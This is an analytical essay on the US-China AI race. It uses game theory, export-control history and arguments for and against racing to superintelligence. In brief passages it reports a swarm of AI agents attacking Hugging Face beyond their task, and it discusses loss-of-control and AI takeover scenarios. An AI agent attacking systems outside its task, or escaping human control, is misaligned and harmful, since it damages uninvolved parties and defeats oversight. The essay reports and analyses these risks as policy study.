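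How a country organises its economy matters too. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) points to how far private firms must obey the state and how closely civilian and military industry are connected. He argues that as China's private firms became harder to distinguish from the state, and its civilian industry from its military industry, the United States stopped treating civilian and military buyers differently and restricted exports to the whole country. Kot studied only one case, and he warns that his study may exaggerate the contrast between Chinese state capitalism and American free markets.

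His warning matters because the contrast is common in Washington. Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, wrote in Foreign Affairs that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms", so civilian breakthroughs flow directly to its security services and armed forces. But Hegseth's order to deploy new commercial models quickly would give a Chinese analyst good reason to write the same about the United States. American companies can refuse military contracts more easily than Chinese ones can, but a cautious planner in Beijing would hardly rely on that difference.

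It is less clear whether AI favours attack or defence. When AI is used against nuclear forces, the defender still seems to have the advantage if it adapts. Nobody knows which side has the advantage in hacking. But if the first country to build superintelligence gained a decisive strategic advantage, attack would be enormously favoured, and the world would be in the doubly dangerous corner of Jervis's table. People who disagree about whether superintelligence would bring that advantage will therefore disagree about how frightened each country should be.

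### A game of restraint and racing

A simple game shows why belief in the prize matters so much. Two states each decide whether to race or to restrain themselves, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers are invented and show how much a state values each outcome:

| | The other restrains itself | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best. The worst outcome for either is to hold back while the other races. Let *p* be the probability, in one state's view, that the other will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good when

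4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3.

A government that sees a 60 percent chance that the other will hold back expects a payoff of 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing. It therefore races, although it would much prefer that neither did. If the other government reasons the same way, each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had held back.

Jervis calls this kind of game a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. A hunter who doubts that the others will stay will leave to chase a rabbit. If he voices his doubt, the others have more reason to doubt him. Similarly, an official who warns in public that the other country will never hold back may make that country less likely to hold back.

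Trust can lead both states to hold back in a Stag Hunt, but not if the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p* and holding back is worth 4*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, so racing is better whatever *p* is. Even a state certain that its rival will hold back does better by racing, since it gets 5 instead of 4. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players do what is best for themselves and both end up with 2.

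Even an uncertain belief in a winner-takes-all prize can cause this change. Suppose that racing alone is worth 13 if AI brings a decisive strategic advantage and 3 if it doesn't. If a government puts the chance of that advantage above 10 percent, racing alone is worth more than 4 on average, and promises of restraint from the other side no longer help.

The same belief also makes losing look worse. If racing alone is still worth 3, but restraint alone is worth −10 instead of 0 because the loser might be at the winner's mercy, a state needs to be about 92 percent sure of the other's restraint before holding back is the better choice. That is a lot of trust to ask of a rival, but inspections or a long record of good behaviour might in principle provide it. More trust could therefore persuade a government to stop racing if it only fears being dominated, but not if it wants dominance for itself.

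Jervis recounts that when Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed about how bad it would be to lose the race. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought that if the Russians had the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". In effect, the two groups put different numbers in the top right-hand cell of the table.

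A secure nuclear deterrent raises the payoff for showing restraint while the other side races. A country that falls behind in AI but can still retaliate loses money, influence and perhaps much of its conventional military strength, but its rival still can't safely attack it. If restraint alone is worth 1 instead of 0, the trust needed to justify restraint falls from two-thirds to one-half. Anything that makes China's deterrent look less secure makes restraint in AI riskier for Beijing.

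Governments also face this choice more than once. In the version where racing alone is worth 5, suppose that each state restrains itself until the other races and then races forever. If there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round, neither gains by racing first, because the extra point it gets now is no larger than its expected losses later. This arrangement works only if each state can notice when the other starts racing, which is hard with AI. It also needs a later round in which to punish cheating, and there won't be one if the winner gains permanent control.

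The game leaves out a lot. The United States and China are not in equal positions, since a country with most of the world's AI computing power can safely wait longer before responding. Companies set much of the pace, especially in the United States. Many steps, including export controls, are neither racing nor restraint, because they slow the rival without speeding up AI development at home.

### The chip controls and what followed

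The American controls on chips are the best real example to compare with the theory. They took effect from 7 October 2022 and required companies to get a licence to export advanced AI chips, or the machines for making them, to China. Officials would refuse these licences by default, and they gave their reasons for the controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

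The stated purpose was mainly military. Officials wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous systems, and help design and test nuclear weapons and missiles. They also objected to China's use of it for surveillance. Four of the Chinese organisations that faced wider restrictions had been on an American blacklist since 2015 because of supercomputers that officials believed were helping nuclear weapons work. Officials also cited Jervis's second problem as a reason for the broad scope, writing that the merging of civilian and military industry in China "makes it more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses".

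The Americans also cited an intelligence assessment that China's missile force was becoming "more survivable" and would "ensure an intercontinental second-strike capability". By Jervis's reasoning, a second-strike capability should not alarm a country that has no plans to strike first. The Americans had other grounds for concern, because the same assessment described a much larger arsenal and missiles meant for regional conflicts. But a Chinese planner who already feared a disarming first strike could easily conclude that Washington wanted China's deterrent to stay vulnerable, though it is unknown whether anyone in Beijing did.

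Three weeks before the controls, Sullivan (2022) described a broader aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the United States used to think it enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, but in advanced chips it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". A rival can satisfy that aim only by falling further behind. Sullivan also praised the controls on Russia for showing that such measures could impose costs on adversaries.

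American officials later tried to narrow the message. Kot quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who said in November 2022 that Washington was "not seeking a decoupling from China", and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, who said in April 2023 that it did not mean to stifle China's economic modernisation. He also quotes an analyst who thought the controls were designed to "openly block China's path to become an advanced economic peer". Both readings have some support, because the officials wrote about weapons, but a ban on the best chips for a whole country also affects its hospitals and car makers. Beijing could not check which effect Washington cared about more.

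Some Chinese actions were plainly responses to the controls. In December 2022 China filed a complaint about them at the World Trade Organization. A few weeks earlier, the website of the state broadcaster CGTN had published an opinion piece in which Lamb (2022) answered Sullivan's speech and accused Washington of an "ideological Cold War mentality". The piece shows what state media were willing to publish, though it was not an official statement. In August 2023 China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. Most observers took this as retaliation, though Beijing said it was protecting its national security and not targeting any particular country.

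The link between the controls and Chinese self-reliance is plausible but harder to establish, because nobody can observe how much China would have spent on its chip industry without them. In May 2024 China set up the third phase of its state fund for the industry, with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. On one industry estimate, the Chinese company Naura was the world's sixth-largest maker of chipmaking equipment that year. But the first phase of the fund dates from 2014, and China had been trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips long before 2022. The controls probably strengthened that policy by removing the easiest alternative, which was to buy better American chips. Chinese companies that would have done so had to make do with Chinese chips, which gave Chinese suppliers customers they might not have won otherwise.

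The release of ChatGPT is a rival explanation for why Chinese companies hurried to build language models. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the controls took effect, so it is nearly impossible to separate the chatbot's effect from that of the controls. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that the chatbot's success made Beijing afraid of falling behind and of losing control of information at home. China responded by regulating generative AI and promoting its own. This too is a security dilemma, although OpenAI was a private company launching a product and had no intention of threatening the Communist Party.

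In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. Zeng argues that R1 caused anxiety and insecurity in the United States and intensified the race. Some Americans thought US export controls on chips had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to do more with fewer chips. Others thought DeepSeek would have done better still with more chips, and wanted tighter controls. R1 alone can't settle the disagreement, because both groups expected Chinese engineers to be good.

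Fear of China was probably not the only thing shaping American policy after DeepSeek, since fear alone should have made the export controls steadily stricter. In April 2025 Washington blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. But in July it said it would allow them again, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security formally adopted a more flexible policy for reviewing such sales, even as Hegseth was telling the armed forces to speed up their own use of AI.

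Selling the chips doesn't seem to have reassured Beijing much. Within weeks of Washington's decision to allow H20 sales again, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. They may have feared hidden controls or wanted to protect Chinese manufacturers. Either way, China still had reason to build its own supply, because the next president could stop the sales again. Jervis notes as a general point that no government can bind its successors.

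The US and Chinese governments can each truthfully say that they were responding to the other, and the sequence has no obvious beginning. When American officials wrote the 2022 export controls, they cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. That aim comes from China's 2017 plan, which was partly a response to other countries' AI strategies.

### What if the two governments really disagree?

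The security dilemma explains why states that could coexist become rivals. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), the political scientist Charles Glaser describes Jervis's theory as being about states with "fundamentally compatible goals". If their goals aren't compatible, better information may only confirm that each side was right to be afraid.

Jervis gives the example of Europe between the wars, when Britain and France worried that reacting too strongly to German rearmament would create a needless conflict. Their restraint would have been sensible if Germany had been content with the status quo, but Hitler wasn't, and it gave him time.

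Taiwan is the clearest real disagreement between the United States and China. Beijing claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, while Washington sells it weapons and opposes any change to its status by force. Sharing information would not remove that conflict. The conflict also makes it harder to tell whether military AI is meant for defence or attack. Jervis notes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences, which look purely defensive. Similarly, Chinese systems that keep American ships away from the Chinese coast could also protect an invasion fleet, and American systems for sinking that fleet could also strike targets in China.

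The two governments' stated aims for AI are partly incompatible too. Only one country can achieve Trump's stated goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. China's goal of becoming a world leader in AI leaves more room for a second country, and its wish for self-reliance need not threaten other countries, though it may hurt the companies that used to sell it chips. Parts of the conflict therefore look negotiable. Sullivan, at least, thinks a real rivalry is manageable. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said the Biden administration's approach was to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to prevent a conflict.

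Even a sincere offer of restraint can fail if it suits one side better than the other. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports one study's conclusion that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. China would see the same problem in an agreement to freeze AI at today's level, because it would also freeze the American lead in chips. The same study found that the superpowers agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons only after both had become vulnerable to each other.

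### Is "arms race" the right name?

In a 2021 article in the Texas National Security Review, Paul Scharre of CNAS argued that the competition in AI is not an arms race. He said that military spending on AI was too small to meet scholars' usual definition of one, and that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree with him about AI as a whole but accept that the wider competition could contain an arms race in military AI. The work she cites includes later work by Scharre.

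The spending part of his argument is out of date, since Hegseth has now told the Pentagon to treat military AI as a race. The other part still matters for the game above, because if AI is like electricity, the runner-up can catch up, and racing alone is worth closer to 3 than to 13. In that case, each country would also build a great deal of AI even if the other did not exist, so rapid progress is poor evidence of fear. But a security dilemma doesn't require an arms race in the strict sense. Scharre himself warned that believing in an arms race could lead armed forces to cut corners on testing, which would be dangerous even if the belief was wrong.

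Sarah Kreps accepts that there is a race and argues, unusually, that a faster one could be safer. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she writes that the main danger is uncertainty about what rivals can do and what they intend. She expects this uncertainty to be worst in the "pre-AGI zone", the long period when everyone thinks a transformative system is coming but nobody knows who is close. Her precedent is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while deeply unsure about each other. She argues that faster progress would shorten the pre-AGI zone. AGI could then help governments forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction, so fewer crises would start by mistake.

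Kreps's defence of speed assumes enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress. She suggests that they could track computing power, audit hardware and monitor data centres' electricity use. She also admits that openness is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may put itself at a disadvantage.

Kreps's case for openness is better than her case for speed. All the measures she lists would work at least as well if AI developed slowly, and inspectors would have more time to set them up. Developers in a hurry also test less. Miles Brundage, who argues against racing in the same collection, reports that AI companies sometimes used to hold back new models for many months, but now often give outside testers only days or weeks. The two also disagree about how long the uncertain period will last. Kreps puts AGI 15 to 30 years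 away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, faster development can't shorten that period by much.

Openness helps only when the truth is reassuring. Suppose that, in the first version of the game, each government thinks the other is 60 percent likely to hold back, when the real figure is 90 percent. Both will race until they learn the real figure, and then both will stop. If the real figure is 30 percent, learning it gives them a stronger reason to race. Data on chips and electricity would mostly show what a rival can do, and a government that learns its rival is a year ahead may be more frightened than when it could only guess.

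## Can racing be justified as a way to prevent a catastrophe?

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously still want their own country to build it first. They argue that somebody will build it anyway, so it should be a country that is careful and doesn't oppress people. A government that believes this can race without wanting to dominate anyone, and may even think it is helping the rest of the world.

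### The build-first argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will soon build AI powerful enough to change the world's balance of power.
2. Whoever builds it first will largely decide what happens next, and may gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The rival would be less careful than we would, or more oppressive.
4. The rival will carry on whatever we do.

Racing can protect a country, at least if it wins, from an oppressive rival that would keep control of its AI and use it to rule everyone else. A careless rival might instead lose control of its AI, which could kill people everywhere, including the rival's own citizens. Racing much less obviously protects anyone from this, because the winner of a hurried race could lose control too.

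Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake", and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats that passage as the essence of the view. He also made a safety argument, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". On his account, a country needs to be well ahead to be able to slow down and work on alignment when AI development becomes dangerous. He expected Washington to use the same lead to set up an international safety regime.

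Dario Amodei of Anthropic has held a similar view for years. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), in October 2024 he wanted a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". He worries about China in particular because it is "currently autocratic and operates a high-tech surveillance state", as quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a forum post that disputes his position.

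By September 2026 he had changed his mind about how fast AI should progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for a slowdown because AI had begun to help build its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company whose systems had nothing to do with their task. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits first, and governments to approach China afterwards. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he still insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States. He backed controls on chips, protection against model theft, and measures against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

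In November he wrote more bluntly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent summed up the argument on 8 September 2026, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress. Others have used China as a reason to reject safety rules altogether. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against AI safety regulation. People who accept roughly the same premises want different policies. Aschenbrenner wanted speed first and caution later, Amodei wants caution now and a lead throughout, and Andreessen wanted no AI safety regulation.

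China could make the same argument just as well, with America as the careless or oppressive rival. But Rendall and colleagues think that so far only Washington is promoting the story of a race to superintelligence. Hu Xiaofeng and Wang Li, the Chinese military writers who urged haste, feared defeat and did not claim that China had to save the world from reckless American AI. Chinese critics of Amodei have made a different argument. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling his plan an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

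### What racing does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of how competition makes teams less careful. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

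A safe victory is worth 1 to the team that wins it and 1 − *e* to its rivals, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The teams don't care who wins if *e* is 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by *g*. The laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *g*, which is then its chance of a safe victory. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It will leave the leader alone as long as

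*s* − *g* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ *g* / *e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (*g* / *e*), up to a maximum of 1, because any more would tempt the laggard to cut corners and overtake. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the risk of disaster is 70 percent. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead reduces the risk to 40 percent.

More competitors increase the risk. Suppose enmity is 1, skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Two teams will each choose a safety level of 0.5, while five will each choose 0.2, which raises the risk from 50 to 80 percent.

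Knowledge can also increase the risk. If the two teams in that example learn each other's skill, the average risk rises from 50 to 67 percent. Teams in a close race then know that a small cut in safety will decide it. Teams in a lopsided race become more careful, but not enough to offset the added risk in close races.

These percentages depend on an invented scale and are not forecasts. The direction of each effect is more useful, and some of the effects support Aschenbrenner's argument. In the model, a large lead allows the leader to be careful, as he said. But the model fixes the lead before the race begins, whereas a real country has to build its lead and may make an enemy by doing so. Suppose export controls widen the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety then falls from 0.6 to 0.5, making a disaster more likely despite the larger lead.

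The result about knowledge is also a problem for people who want more openness, such as Sarah Kreps, but it concerns knowledge of skill. The teams in the model never see how careful the others are. Amodei wants each company to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. A rival that trusted these evaluators would have less reason to fear that it alone was being careful.

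The laggard may also care less about caution because it has less to lose. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose 2023 open letter called for a pause. The outcome for the model's two players depends on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad a loss of control would be, and how sure they are that the prize exists. In one outcome, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to the article, the laggard stops doing this when it fears a catastrophe more, and taking away its chips does not have the same effect. If that is right, Chinese fear of losing control of AI also protects the United States.

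Some evidence suggests that competition reduces caution in practice. Miles Brundage has observed that AI companies now give outside testers much less time, as the Armstrong model would predict. But those companies compete mainly with each other, and they would probably hurry even if China had no AI industry. Hegseth's order to the armed forces to put speed ahead of perfect alignment is better evidence that competition between states can reduce caution.

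### Comparing the costs

A worked example shows when a country might reasonably race anyway. Suppose a catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of happening if both countries race, and a 10 percent chance if one holds back and the other proceeds without haste. A country that races wins half the time. If it holds back, the rival builds powerful AI first and dominates it, unless a catastrophe happens instead. Let a catastrophe cost 1 and domination by the rival cost *d*. The expected costs are:

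- Racing: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × *d* = 0.2 + 0.4*d*
- Holding back: 0.1 + 0.9*d*

On these numbers, racing is less harmful only if *d* is more than 0.2. A government that thinks domination is a quarter as bad as a catastrophe (*d* = 0.25) should therefore race.

But racing in this example doubles the chance of a catastrophe, while cutting the chance of domination from 90 to 40 percent. The government protects itself by increasing a risk that falls on everybody.

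The threshold of 0.2 depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time:

| Change | Racing pays only if *d* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| A racer wins a quarter of the time instead of half | 0.33 |
| Winning concentrates power at home, which costs half as much as foreign domination | 0.33 |
| A race has a 40 percent risk of catastrophe | 0.5 |
| The first builder dominates only one time in five | 1 |
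| Holding back has an even chance of making the rival stop too | 3 |
| The rival alone is as dangerous as a race (20 percent) | 0 |

The rival's response matters most. If one country's restraint has a 50 percent chance of getting the other to stop, racing makes sense only for a government that thinks domination is three times as bad as a catastrophe. If the chance is above 56 percent, racing never makes sense on these numbers. Bessent's claim that China won't pause is therefore very important to the argument, and it is a pity that he stated it as plain fact. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted if the other side is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because what each side does affects what the other does.

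The case for racing also depends heavily on how decisive an advantage the winner would gain. If both countries keep a secure nuclear deterrent, the country that builds the AI first may gain a great deal without being able to dominate the other. For anyone who thinks the winner would have only a one in five chance of dominating its rival, racing is justified only if being dominated would be worse than the catastrophe.

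The last row of the table contains the best case for racing. If the rival is so careless that its unhurried AI is as dangerous as a race, holding back does not reduce the risk. If the rival alone would cause a catastrophe 30 percent of the time, racing lowers the risk to 20 percent. People who want to justify racing on grounds of safety need to show that the rival alone would be more dangerous than a race.

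Those who defend racing on these grounds have not shown that China is the more careless country. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were American, and so was the official who told his armed forces to worry less about imperfect alignment. A Chinese official could cite both as evidence that America is the careless one, though they do not prove that Chinese developers are more careful. China is more secretive, so outsiders might not hear about similar accidents there.

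Whether racing is justified also depends on whose interests count. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. A government that considers foreign domination as bad as human extinction would build it. People in Brazil or Kenya might compare the two outcomes differently, and they would also die in the catastrophe. Racing could therefore be in one government's interest and still be wrong. Katzke and Futerman cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere and thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

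Governments in a crisis may not reason like Compton. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind a rival. The warning is surprising from Wang, who, according to Transformer, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025, when he ran Scale AI, telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

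### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the case for racing should also believe that racing is extremely dangerous. They do not claim to know whether superintelligence is near or how likely people are to lose control of it.

The case for racing depends on superintelligence giving its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed states. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep roughly level and nobody would gain such an advantage, so AI would have to improve very fast, perhaps by improving itself. An AI that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat its makers, and it would be hardest to control if it improved that fast, because methods that work on one generation may fail on the next and engineers would have little time to find new ones.

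In the worked example, people therefore cannot choose the most convenient number in each row. The threshold of 0.2 comes from assuming that the first builder always dominates and that the risk is a fairly modest 20 percent. If progress is fast enough for the prize to be decisive, the risk in a race may be nearer 40 percent, which raises the threshold to 0.5. If progress is slow enough to keep the risk at 20 percent, the first builder may dominate only one time in five, and the threshold is 1.

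Katzke and Futerman see two other dangers. A rival that expected to lose might attack before the AI was finished. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. Amodei and Aschenbrenner want democracies to win, but a crash programme run in secret would give this power to a small group with little public debate. Aschenbrenner hoped to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" of the US constitution, but that is a weak safeguard against a group that could defeat the army.

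From this they conclude that two well-informed governments would both prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only out of distrust. In their game, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, mutual racing is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint is the better choice when 10*p* is at least 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least one-ninth. A state would need only about 11 percent confidence that its rival will hold back, compared with the two-thirds required when mutual restraint is only slightly better than racing alone. Inspections could therefore work even if they were quite imperfect.

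The conclusion follows from the numbers, but the numbers are based on the assumption that winning the race alone is nearly as bad as racing together. Someone who thinks a careful country could win without a war, control its AI and remain a democracy will rate racing alone far above 2, and perhaps above 10. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to doubt that a country could do this, but they don't prove that every government must rank the outcomes as they do.

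Their optimism about inspections is harder to accept. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI because satellites could see the enormous data centres it would need. But companies are already building enormous data centres to serve customers, and a model trained for sale could be the one that leads to superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing depends less on a single assumption. They list five ways in which advanced AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

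- AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- Somebody who controls obedient AI uses it to seize power.
- A state goes to war to stop a rival's programme.
- Many smaller disruptions add up to a collapse.
- People gradually hand over so much power to AI that they can't get it back.

Technical alignment research directly addresses only the first of these five risks. If each had an independent 5 percent chance, the total risk would be about 23 percent, and perfect alignment would lower it only to about 19 percent. The other four would have to be addressed by new laws, treaties and institutions, and faster work in a laboratory does not speed up legislatures.

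They also argue that racing weakens safety research itself. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is useful only if the developer can stop when the result is bad, and stopping is the hardest thing for a developer to do in a race. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

For these reasons, they lower the value of mutual racing in their game from 2 to 1, while leaving racing alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3 and restraint alone at 0. That change by itself does not make restraint the better choice. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, because racing is worth more to a state whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0), and when both race, each now gets 1 instead of 2. Their case against racing therefore depends on showing that racing alone is worth less than it seems, or that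 a state can influence whether its rival races.

They have a strong point, at least about the value of racing. A country with advanced AI might well defeat one with today's AI, but it would not necessarily defeat one whose AI is only slightly behind. They cite an article in which Brundage and Grace Werner argue that catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward, because a follower can also learn from the leader's models. Followers can also steal from the leader. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, and only the fifth would stop the best-resourced government hackers. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination when factories, energy and engineers still matter. Those who want a decisive lead need to explain this, and a few months' advantage in software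 does not seem to be enough.

Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (October 2026) describe a "triple risk". A country that races could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or people could lose control of the AI. Arms races have always carried the first two risks. The third is new, and it means there may be no winner. Because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum co-wrote the paper, it is not independent support for their earlier work. But it adds a useful idea, the "unilateralist's curse". If several developers judge separately whether a system is safe to build, the least cautious of them decides for everyone. With five developers who each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 41 percent.

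### Can a country slow down and stay ahead?

Those who favour a lead can accept much of this and still argue that the worst danger is a close race, in which being careful means risking falling behind, and that a comfortable lead avoids it. Anthropic argues in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. Protecting that lead by denying China chips would be safer than an all-out sprint, since it does not require American engineers to hurry.

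Amodei also responds to the claim that fast development leaves too little time for safety research. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models are an "endless gold mine of insight", and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Some racers argue that development should be fast because alignment research needs powerful models. Amodei agrees that it needs them, but he wants time to study the ones that now exist.

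But a country that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead before its rival catches up. Suppose China is six months behind and keeps up its pace while the United States works at half speed. China catches up after a year, in which the United States has done six months' work. The United States has gained six months for safety but has lost its lead. Kahl and Mitre thought that the best Chinese models were only months behind, so the United States would fall behind if it took an extra year or two, unless China also slowed down.

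This calculation may be too pessimistic. If Chinese companies make progress partly by learning from American models, they will slow down somewhat when the Americans do. Export controls could slow them further, though The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Some safety measures also cause very little delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. The estimate excludes a pause, which most of its supporters want China to join anyway. If the estimate is roughly right, the race is a poor reason to reject testing requirements, whatever one thinks of a longer slowdown.

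A lead also makes the world safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it for caution. Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would do so when the time came. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, because the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned. Trump's reply to Amodei's essay supports their doubt. He had a chance to use some of the American lead for caution, but said he wanted to keep the lead. The White House has since encouraged companies to take steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. This is some evidence that it would give up part of the lead, but letting in evaluators gives up very little.

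Companies have the same problem. Amodei says that Anthropic can best push its competitors towards better safety practices when it is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by leading, Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. This does more harm than good if the practices are not good enough, and nobody will know whether they are until someone has built superintelligence.

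If the aim is to stop a careless rival from causing a catastrophe, helping the rival be careful is more direct than racing. No government gains from another's loss of control over its AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They recommend likewise sharing solutions to AI alignment, which a country could do without first winning a race or signing a treaty.

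But sharing research can also make racing more tempting. Suppose it halves both risks in the worked example, to 10 percent in a race and 5 percent if one country holds back. Racing is then the better choice for a country whenever *d* is more than 0.1. A government that puts *d* at 0.15 would have held back before and will now race, so the chance of catastrophe stays at 10 percent. That government is still better off, because it runs a smaller risk of domination, but the rest of the world is no safer than before.

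## Would a state that expected to lose attack first?

A government that expects a rival to win the AI race could try to catch up, settle for second place or attack the rival's AI programme. The last option is a preventive attack, meant to stop the rival from becoming stronger. The attacker only has to think that its position will get worse if it waits. It need not think that the rival is about to strike, as a frightened leader in a nuclear crisis might.

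People in Washington have begun to discuss such attacks openly. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power through AGI. According to Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, the report also raises the option of striking Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI first. The newspaper called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and reported that the lead author, Jacob Stokes, had conceded that strikes could lead to military escalation. A Chinese planner who already distrusts Washington could easily read the report as a warning, even though a think tank's list of options is not American policy. Data centres have already been attacked in a real conflict, when Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

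Most writers on the subject worry about the opposite case, in which China attacks because American companies are ahead.

### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so there is nearly always some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", James Fearon asked why states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers, known as a commitment problem, was that a state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival fairly later, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is strong. Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

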